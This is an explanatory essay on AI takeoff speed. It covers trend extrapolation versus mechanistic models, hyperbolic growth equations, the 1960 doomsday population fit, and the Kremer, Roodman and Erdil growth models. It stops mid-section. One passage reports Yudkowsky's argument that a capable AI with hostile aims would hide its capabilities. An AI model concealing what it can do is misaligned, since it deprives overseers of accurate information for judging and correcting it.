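# Why trend extrapolation does not always predict slow AI takeoff

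## What takeoff speed means, and why trends came to stand for slowness

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on economic growth become very large. Some researchers expect it to last hours or months, others many years, and many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only another technology that contributes to growth. Developers would have time to study weaker systems and governments would have time to react if takeoff lasted years, but they would have almost none if it lasted weeks.

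Forecasters use either trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past data and continues it, or a mechanistic model, which starts from equations for what causes the quantity to grow. Trend extrapolation has a reputation for forecasting slow takeoff, and mechanistic modeling for forecasting explosive growth. These reputations come partly from who argued what, and partly from confusion over the word "slow".

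### Duration and jumps

Takeoff speed ordinarily refers to duration. A slow takeoff lasts many years and a fast one lasts months to a few years. People have chosen different start and end points for measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, finds both terms hard to pin down and prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries and materials. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%.

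Growth can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a sudden jump away from the earlier curve, but a quantity can grow a thousandfold in a year along a smooth one. Whether a graph shows a jump also depends on what one plots. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's IQ grows at the same rate in both years, but a graph of social impact would show a sudden jump.

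People who merge the two questions usually say "slow" when they mean "smooth". Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that this misdescribes how long takeoff would take. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI to build better AI from early on, and the gains speed up further development, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner on average.

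### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Much of this usage goes back to "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies to the essay passage by passage and argues over it with Christiano. Christiano predicted that world output (gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year) would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

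World output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. So Christiano's "slow" scenario includes a stretch of growth far above anything in the modern record, followed by growth several times faster again. He thought the move from 50% to 100% annual growth would probably take years, rather than months or decades. He also thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, according to the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. He argued against a scenario in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30% on the way.

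His "slow" therefore means continuous, and a takeoff can be slow in this sense and still be one that most people would call alarmingly quick. Cotra says the same of the present debate. On the view that specialists call slow, AI still improves AI in a feedback loop, and progress grows faster than any exponential. The loop is more gradual because machines must automate the physical side of the industry as well, but the world still goes from automated science to unrecognisable in only years.

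Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will have almost as large an effect on growth. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse AI will probably come first, but not that its effect will be almost as large. He replies that a precursor with 95% of the technology can have well under 10% of the impact. His usual example is chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain design but don't build spaceships.

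Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies will select strongly for usefulness, so they are unlikely to leave a huge, easy improvement unused for years. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it does not show that usefulness rises smoothly, which his argument requires. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

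### How the two sides got their methods

The argument predates Christiano's essay. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson reasoned from economic history and expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. He had also fitted a series of growth modes to the long record of world output. Christiano later took up the gradualist case and added the histories of particular technologies, such as chess programs and ships, which had improved along fairly regular curves.

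Yudkowsky reasoned from causes, starting with an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and so on. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further thinking an AI gets in return for the thinking it puts into improving its own thinking.

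He illustrated the question with the first man-made critical fission reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons from each fission caused an average of k = 1.0006 further fissions. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from the physics, but an experimenter who watched only the graph of neutron levels, and kept adding uranium because he assumed the trend would continue, could have killed many students.

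Yudkowsky then set out what different returns would mean for AI:

- In the "fizzle" (k below 1), exponentially more effort buys only linear gains. An AI that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w), and reinvesting that adds next to nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 and the next is 6.915, after which the sequence hardly moves.
- In the "combustion" (k slightly above 1), AI joins an economy of billions of people and growth rises gradually to a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
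- In the "explosion" (k well above 1, with quick reinvestment), the AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and becomes far more capable before anyone has built a new chip factory.

The argument for a fizzle is causal, like the argument for an explosion, but it predicts stagnation. Yudkowsky cites a forecast from Hanson's historical work in which the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, which is very fast by ordinary standards. Hanson said he had never disputed that an AI economy would grow faster than the present one, but he doubted that a single AI system could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

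Yudkowsky objected to extrapolation because a trend holds only while its causes hold. He put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power for a given price) to the point where a cheap computer matches a human brain, and then to a billion times that. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the engineers were minds running a million times faster than people, so that they got through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Would their next generation of chips still take a year and a half? Christiano also argued from causes when he responded to the idea of self-improving AI. He said that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it.

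Neither man kept strictly to one method. Yudkowsky continued to use the chimpanzee analogy after arguing that analogies settle nothing, as the Astral Codex Ten essay points out. He also extrapolated world output, which he expected in the 2021 exchange "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He gave two reasons: regulators would delay the deployment of useful but imperfect AI, and a capable AI with hostile aims would hide what it could do. On his account, GDP growth that stays on trend is no evidence against a fast takeoff.

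### The assumption at full strength

There is still a serious case for associating trends with slowness. Forecasters who extrapolate have only past data to work from, and over the few decades with good data, most of what people measure has grown close to exponentially. Yudkowsky's own 2013 list includes world output, several measures of computing with doubling times between one and three years, and the yearly number of scientific papers, which doubles in about 27 years. Extending an exponential keeps its doubling time constant. To predict an acceleration, a forecaster needs a reason for growth to speed up, and the best-known reason is a mechanism, AI doing AI research. So people who trust trends should expect gradual change rather than the explosion predicted by people who trust mechanisms.

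The association of trends with slow takeoff and mechanisms with fast takeoff is weaker than it looks. A longer record may fit a curve that grows faster than exponentially, so a trend isn't necessarily exponential. Causal models can also include inputs that nobody can speed up, not only feedback that accelerates.

### The growth equation

One equation covers both kinds of forecast. Let y be the quantity that grows, such as world output or the quality of AI software, and suppose that

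dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount added to y per year. The constant a is positive and sets the scale. B describes how the current size of y affects its further growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, g = a·y^B. The sign of B determines how the curve behaves.

If B is 0, g equals the constant a for any value of y, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/g years (23 years at 3%). Exponential growth can still be fast if the doubling time is short, as in the uranium pile. If B is below 0, the growth rate falls as y rises. The quantity keeps increasing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before; at B = −1 the curve is a straight line. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

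Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Suppose B = 1, so that the growth rate doubles each time y doubles and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5. The total never passes 200 years, however many doublings occur. After ten doublings, y is 1,024 times its starting size and about ten weeks remain before year 200, when the curve becomes infinite. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the equation must fail before then.

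The time left can be worked out from the current growth rate. Because g = a·y^B, a 1% rise in y raises g by about B%. So g itself grows at the proportional rate B·g, which means

dg/dt = B·g²

It is easier to follow 1/g. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B. In other words 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year, in a straight line, and growth becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Starting from 1/g and losing B a year, that takes

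time left = 1/(B·g)

In the example above the starting growth rate is 0.5% a year, and 1/(1 × 0.005) is indeed 200 years. For a quantity that now grows at 3% a year the formula gives:

| B | What happens to the growth rate | Time left to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | falls, reaching 2% after 33 years | none occurs |
| 0 | stays at 3% | none occurs |
| 0.1 | rises | 333 years |
| 0.5 | rises | 67 years |
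| 1 | rises | 33 years |
| 2 | rises | 17 years |

Small values of B deserve some caution. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.1 is consistent with anything from a singularity in 167 years to no singularity, and a few decades of noisy data may not be enough to tell these apart.

The equation also makes Christiano's test precise. Each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before, so at B = 2 a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling. For any positive B up to 2, the four-year doubling ends by the time the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as "slow". At B = 1, the four-year doubling ends four years before the singularity and the one-year doubling begins two years before it. Above B = 2, the takeoff counts as "fast", even though the curve is still smooth.

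The eight cases that follow begin with four curves fitted to data and then turn to four causal models.

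## The 1960 population curve that reached infinity in 2026

The first of the eight cases is a curve for world population. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The fitted value was 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

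### The formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be an exception because they can communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and if the coalition is large enough, humanity as a whole becomes a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster. They wrote the growth rate of the population N as

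(1/N)·dN/dt = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the growth equation given earlier, with B = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, which they called "doomsday", and K sets the scale. They collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, checked that the estimates were independent of one another, and found the best-fitting constants by least squares:

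- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Because k is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

They also asked how early somebody could have predicted the date. With the population figures available in his own time, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Running the formula backwards gave a reasonable figure of about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They pointed out that the formula therefore breaks down at the early end as well.

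It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the rest. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as the latest prophet of human extinction. The paper says that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, but it then proposes avoiding this through some social mechanism that holds population constant, which in 1960 meant halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family.

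### What happened to population

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The population figures up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Later figures are United Nations estimates reported in Sputnik's *FAO: World Population Up by 800 Million Since 2015* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *The World's Population Is Growing*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
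|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2015 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| mid-2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date when the formula reached infinity. A few years later the prediction overtook the real population, and by the middle of 2026 it was nearly 60 times the real figure.

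The formula's failure showed up earlier in the growth rate than in the population total. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, its fastest rate ever and faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1970s the formula predicted 1.9%, and actual growth was slightly lower. In the 1980s it predicted 2.4%, and actual growth was 1.8%. Growth has since dropped to an average of about 1% a year between 2015 and 2025, while the formula's rate for mid-2026 is nearly 270%. In 1990, someone who checked only the population total would have thought the formula was accurate or, if anything, too low, although growth had stopped accelerating about twenty years earlier.

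### Kremer's explanation

The coalition argument gives only a loose reason for growth to speed up. Kremer gave a more definite one: more people produce more ideas, ideas raise the food supply, and more food raises population.

He starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, P:

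growth rate of A = q·P

where q measures how inventive the average person is.

Better technology raises output, but because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer writes output as A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is between 0 and 1. Income per person is then A·P^(α−1), which falls as population rises if technology stays the same.

The remaining step comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above a certain level, ȳ, people have more surviving children, and population grows until income is back at ȳ. So A·P^(α−1) = ȳ, and solving for P gives

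P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is two-thirds, which Kremer thinks about right for a farming economy. The exponent is then 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. In general population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and since technology grows at the rate q·P,

growth rate of P = [q/(1−α)]·P

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. In the growth equation this means B = 1, almost exactly the value from the 1960 fit, which used no economics. The prediction applies to the whole world, or to regions that have no contact with each other. It doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer says Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other people invented.

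### His two tests

Kremer first tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He found that each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year (standard error 0.026). If technology had advanced independently of population, growth rates would have been unrelated to population size. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Three other sets of estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

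This is good evidence that growth sped up over the long run. It is weaker evidence that population was the cause, since the ancient figures are uncertain and anything else that rose at an accelerating rate would also have fitted. Kremer considered one rival explanation, in which each invention makes the next easier and population doesn't matter. To match the long record, this effect would have to be so strong that when technology doubled after the Second World War, it would have begun advancing eight times as fast, but nothing close to that speedup occurred.

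His other test gets closer to the cause. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and left several groups of people with almost no contact. Kremer assumes that they started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, so the larger regions had more potential inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus, the regions looked like this:

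| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but lagged behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had nothing to do with technology, the other four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

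Five regions is a small sample, however, and a big landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the sizes of the differences badly. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to make the model's constant about six times as large as the one from his long-run test. The model then gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of his estimate for 1500. He suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality may account for some of this. I think the ranking of the regions supports his mechanism, but the magnitudes give no reason to trust it for precise forecasts.

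### The link that broke

In the simple model, population catches up with the food supply immediately. Real populations can't grow that fast, so income per person starts to rise when technology advances quickly enough. Kremer's fuller model assumes that higher income raises population growth in poor societies and lowers it in rich ones. Growth may fall in rich societies because parents with higher wages, particularly women, give up more income when they spend time on children, and because people who stay longer in education tend to have fewer children. Once income passes the point where its effect reverses, further technological progress slows population growth without famine or any other disaster.

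Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun and chose this assumption partly because it matched what had happened, so his model explains the break but did not predict it. The slowdown has continued since then. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, dpa-AFX reports. That is the family size von Foerster wanted, although nobody built his control mechanism for the world. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility in 2026 is probably below the replacement level for the first time, according to APN's *World Birth Rate Falls Below Replacement Level for the First Time*.

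Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) shows the same break in the world economy. It graphs how long world output took to double at different points in history. Until about 1960, the doubling times shrink along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early 21st century, and then they stop shrinking. By the rough figures in Christiano's earlier blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling after AD 1 took 1,000 years, and the following ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. If the pattern had continued, the next doubling would have taken around a decade or less, but it took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

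Alexander's horizontal axis counts years back from 2020, which he admits is arbitrary. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *1960* complained that he had left out many points, including periods when the economy shrank. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and shows the same pattern. That removes the arbitrary date but doesn't explain the missing points.

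Alexander's explanation is Kremer's mechanism, which he credits to von Foerster. For most of history, more money meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more researchers. Industry then found a way to raise output by building machines instead of adding people, but "tractors can't invent things". A richer society can send more of its people to university, but its population no longer rises automatically with output. He thinks AI could restore the link by letting money buy researchers again.

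Falling fertility can't fully explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population is now 2.7 times its 1960 level, so technology should be advancing 2.7 times as fast, but productivity figures for the decades after World War II already showed no such acceleration. Kremer discusses a modification by the economist Charles Jones, in which a given number of researchers achieve smaller percentage gains as technology advances. Technology then settles into a constant growth rate if population grows at a constant rate.

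Jones's change would not have prevented the explosion by itself; the decisive change was that richer people stopped having more children. Kremer works out an extreme case in which each invention adds the same amount to technology, however advanced it already is. As long as more food still leads to more people, the growth rate of population rises with P^(2/3), so B is two-thirds and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

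### The 2025 refit

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time. On this plot, a hyperbola with B = 1 is a straight line falling to zero, so departures from it are easy to see.

He found that no single hyperbola fits all of history. From 10,000 to 3,000 BC, growth was nearly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then sped up gradually, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 population followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 2026 date predicted in 1960.

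The jump around 1700 matters because Alexander, following Christiano, argues that the Industrial Revolution continued the same hyperbola, with the gains starting to appear as higher incomes instead of more people. When Kremer tested statistically for a break in 1800, his results differed depending on whether he included the decades after 1960. Yakovenko attributes the jump to fossil fuels and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But both rose steeply throughout that period, so the correlation doesn't establish what caused what. If he is right about the jump, the trend that pointed to the 2020s had lasted about three centuries, not the two thousand years that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted.

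After 2000 the inverse curve bends away from zero. Yakovenko therefore replaced the hyperbola with

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This formula is almost the same as the old one far from 2030, but close to 2030 the added term, 32², keeps the population finite. The curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He interprets the date when the old formula reached infinity as the date when the population peaks.

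I find this reading unconvincing. The formula is symmetrical, so the decline after 2030 mirrors the rise before it, and he had data only for the rise. The UN already estimates the population at 8.3 billion, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. Population is still growing because the large generations born in recent decades are now having children, as Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research told dpa-AFX. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who think that estimate is too high, put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

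The 1960 forecast is a clear counterexample to the idea that extrapolating trends predicts gradual change. The trend was real, and extrapolating it predicted a population explosion within a single lifetime. Nothing in the fitted curve showed why the forecast would fail, but a forecaster could have tested one of Kremer's steps by checking whether people who grew richer were still having more children.

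## Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of world output

World output growth has slowed less than population growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the hyperbolic equation to output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found that the fitted curve reaches infinity in about 2047. David Roodman was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether the shape of past growth could help predict the future. He chose output over population because he thought it better measured a society's capacity to innovate.

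### Why an exponential fits badly

Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BC he assumed 4 million people living on $400 a year each, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series mainly reflects population.

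An exponential curve through the first and last figures in the series doubles every 776 years. It puts output in AD 1 at about $12 trillion, roughly what the world produced in 1968, whereas Roodman's estimate is $78 billion. Output grew by only about a quarter in the first 5,000 years of the series and doubled in the last 19.

A hyperbola fits much better. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the same work, Roodman (2020) plots output against the number of years left until 2047, on logarithmic scales. A hyperbola is a straight line on such a graph, and the data lie close to one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from it. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

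### Adding chance to the equation

Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves and treated any departure from the curve as an error. But historical shocks have lasting effects. If a plague shrinks the economy, growth is slower afterwards, because on a hyperbola a smaller economy grows more slowly. An early invention has the opposite effect. Roodman therefore built the shocks into the equation. With Y for output, it is

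dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The term with s is the growth equation from the start of this report, with s in place of a. The constant δ is a steady rate of loss (as machines wear out, for example), so it is normally negative. The last term adds chance, where dW is a new random push up or down at every instant and σ sets its size. Roodman borrowed the method from finance, where analysts use it to model prices and interest rates.

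The equation takes output at one date and gives a probability distribution for output at the next, whether nine years later or 5,000. Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the observed series most probable. He could then score each observation by the share of possible histories that came out below it. An observation at the 50th percentile matches the model's median prediction, and one at the 95th is surprisingly high.

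Chance greatly affects the timing. In one set of twenty simulated histories, all starting from the output of 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000.

### The fitted exponent and the date

In the version that Roodman mildly prefers, B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. The median date of explosion, projected from 2019 output, is 2047. Assuming the equation is right, the 95% range is 16 years either way.

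Roodman hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, since a long enough run of bad shocks could shrink the economy permanently. But in the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is only about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The date depends on which data he used:

| Data | B | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
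| From 10,000 BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman starts in 10,000 BC because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language, and because the older figures are especially conjectural. He drops most of the annual figures because booms and slumps tend to reverse within a few years, which pulls the estimate of B down. Dropping those annual figures matters far more than errors in the ancient estimates. When he multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the date moved only to 2043. Dividing them instead moved it to 2050.

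Roodman also applied the method to population. He got a B of 0.56, about half of what Kremer's method gives, and a median date of 2175. The date is presumably so late because fertility has fallen.

One forum commenter called Roodman's work a useful technical contribution and nothing more, arguing that Kremer had already explained both the acceleration and its end, and that models of early growth usually stop working at some point. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, because a smooth hyperbola would have given much the same date. But Roodman's method also measures how badly the model fits particular periods, which a smooth curve cannot do.

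### The two centuries that fit worst

To see how surprising each observation was, Roodman refitted the model using only the data before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the data up to 1700 implied, which the abstract reports as a two-tailed probability of about 0.1. The next two observations, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had been refitted each time to include the preceding growth. If the model were right, the chance that any given three consecutive observations would all be above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand.

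The error then changes direction, and all four observations since 1990 were surprisingly low. In the fit to the whole series, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 onwards, whereas in a correct model each observation's percentile would be independent of the previous one. Roodman's test for such a pattern gives a p-value of 0.007.

The random term also fits the present poorly. Under the fitted values, a typical shock at the 2019 level of output changes a year's growth by about ten percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. He chose this form of randomness because it makes the equation solvable, and he warned that it might misstate how random history has been.

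The hyperbola describes the acceleration over twelve thousand years well. But it underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades, and the recent error matters more for a forecast.

### From the exponent to a takeoff length

With B at 0.55, the time-left formula, 1/(B·g), gives:

| Growth rate | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 3% | 61 |
| 7% | 26 |
| 30% | 6 |
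| 100% | 1.8 |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" above 30% a year. If takeoff starts there, it lasts about six years, close to the border between fast and slow. Growth takes the preceding 55 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Christiano would call the whole process slow because the four-year doubling ends 8.6 years before the singularity, and the one-year doubling doesn't begin until 3.2 years before it.

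With 3% growth in 2019, the formula gives a singularity in about 2080, more than thirty years later than Roodman's median. The model's date is earlier because its growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy, not from actual recent growth. For an output of $73.6 trillion, s·Y^B is about 7% a year, which leaves 26 years until the singularity.

Davidson, who was Roodman's colleague, thinks this makes the forecast much too aggressive. The model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043. When he started it from growth of 3.5%, the average for world output over the previous twenty years, the date moved to about 2075. When he started it from 2%, closer to recent growth in the richest countries, the date moved to about 2110 or later.

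The delay is so long because the growth rate rises most slowly at first. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and reaching 24% takes another 1.8. In the unadjusted model, the world is therefore already about halfway to explosive growth, measured in doublings. Davidson doesn't claim that his adjusted versions are better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

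He also objects that the predicted date keeps moving later, as Roodman's own results show. With the series cut off in 2000, the median date of explosion was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047.

### The same equation applied to AI

Ege Erdil used the same kind of equation to estimate how long takeoff would last once AI can do AI research. Let x be the output of AI systems and f the resources people put into improving them, both as fractions of world output. While people do the research, x grows by r·f^(1+B) a year. Once AI can replace them, its own output adds to the effort:

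dx/dt = r·(x + f)^(1+B)

Erdil set B at 0.5, based on Roodman's fit. B has no units of time, so the estimate of B would be the same if history had run a thousand times faster. Only r depends on the speed of growth, and Erdil estimated it from the AI industry. AI software revenue rose from about 0.05% of world output in 2021 to 0.06% in 2022, and investment was about 0.1%. These figures give an r of about 3, compared with about 0.05 for the world economy in the same units.

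If the world put all its output into AI from the day such systems arrived, the starting growth rate would be 300% a year, and the time left would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. Output would double in the first 70 days or so. Erdil considered this an upper bound on the speed, because trying to spend so much at once would mostly drive up prices. He thought 10% to 20% of world output was about the most that could go into AI. At 10% of today's output, the formula gives a little over two years.

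When he put ranges on his inputs instead of single numbers, half the simulated takeoffs lasted between one month and one year, and the median was three months. The median rose to a year when he used forecasters' estimates of how large the economy will be when such AI arrives. A later arrival makes takeoff faster in his model, because a bigger economy can put more resources into AI.

Roodman's six years and Erdil's eight months come from almost the same exponent. They differ because the six-year calculation starts from 30% growth and the eight-month calculation starts from 300%.

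That starting rate is a weak point in Erdil's estimate. He measured progress when spending was a thousandth of world output and applied the result to spending a thousand times larger, so a small error in B becomes a large error in r. With the same revenue and investment figures, a B of 0.4 gives an r of 1.6 and a takeoff of 19 months, while a B of 0.6 gives an r of 6.3 and a takeoff of about three months. Both values of B are within one standard deviation of his central estimate. The industry figures also cover AI in general and may be a poor guide to the most advanced systems.

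Erdil also tried a version in which AI takes over research tasks gradually. In that version, annual growth in the year before the singularity was typically 30% to 70%. Some of these takeoffs were slow by Christiano's test, and others were fast.

### Labour, capital and technology

Roodman grounds his equation in economic theory by showing that it is a special case of a standard family of growth models, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In Solow's model, labour, capital and technology together produce output, and people reinvest part of the output in capital. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. Those rates make the whole economy grow steadily, so in Roodman's view Solow assumed the steady growth that the model predicts.

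In Roodman's version, people can invest output in every input, including technology and labour. He also includes human capital, meaning people's skills. To see why growth then speeds up, start with one unit of each input and one unit of output, and suppose that each unit of output adds one unit to every input over a generation:

- After one generation there are 2 units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use the same ideas. Output is 2 × 2 = 4.
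- The next generation adds 4 units to each input, which makes 6. Output is 6 × 6 = 36.
- The generation after that adds 36, which makes 42. Output is 42 × 42 = 1,764.

Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Without the improvements in technology it would only have doubled every generation.

Growth can accelerate in this way even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose a given research budget raises the level of technology, A, by an amount proportional to A^φ. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive. In Roodman's worked example, the economy can settle at a constant size only if φ is below about −9, but he estimates from American data that φ is about −3.

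Such an economy is very sensitive to its starting conditions. In one pair of simulations, both economies began with one unit of people. The one that started with 0.03117 units of technology, capital and skills eventually exploded, around the year 1800, while the one that started with 0.03107 decayed towards nothing.

### Workers that output can buy

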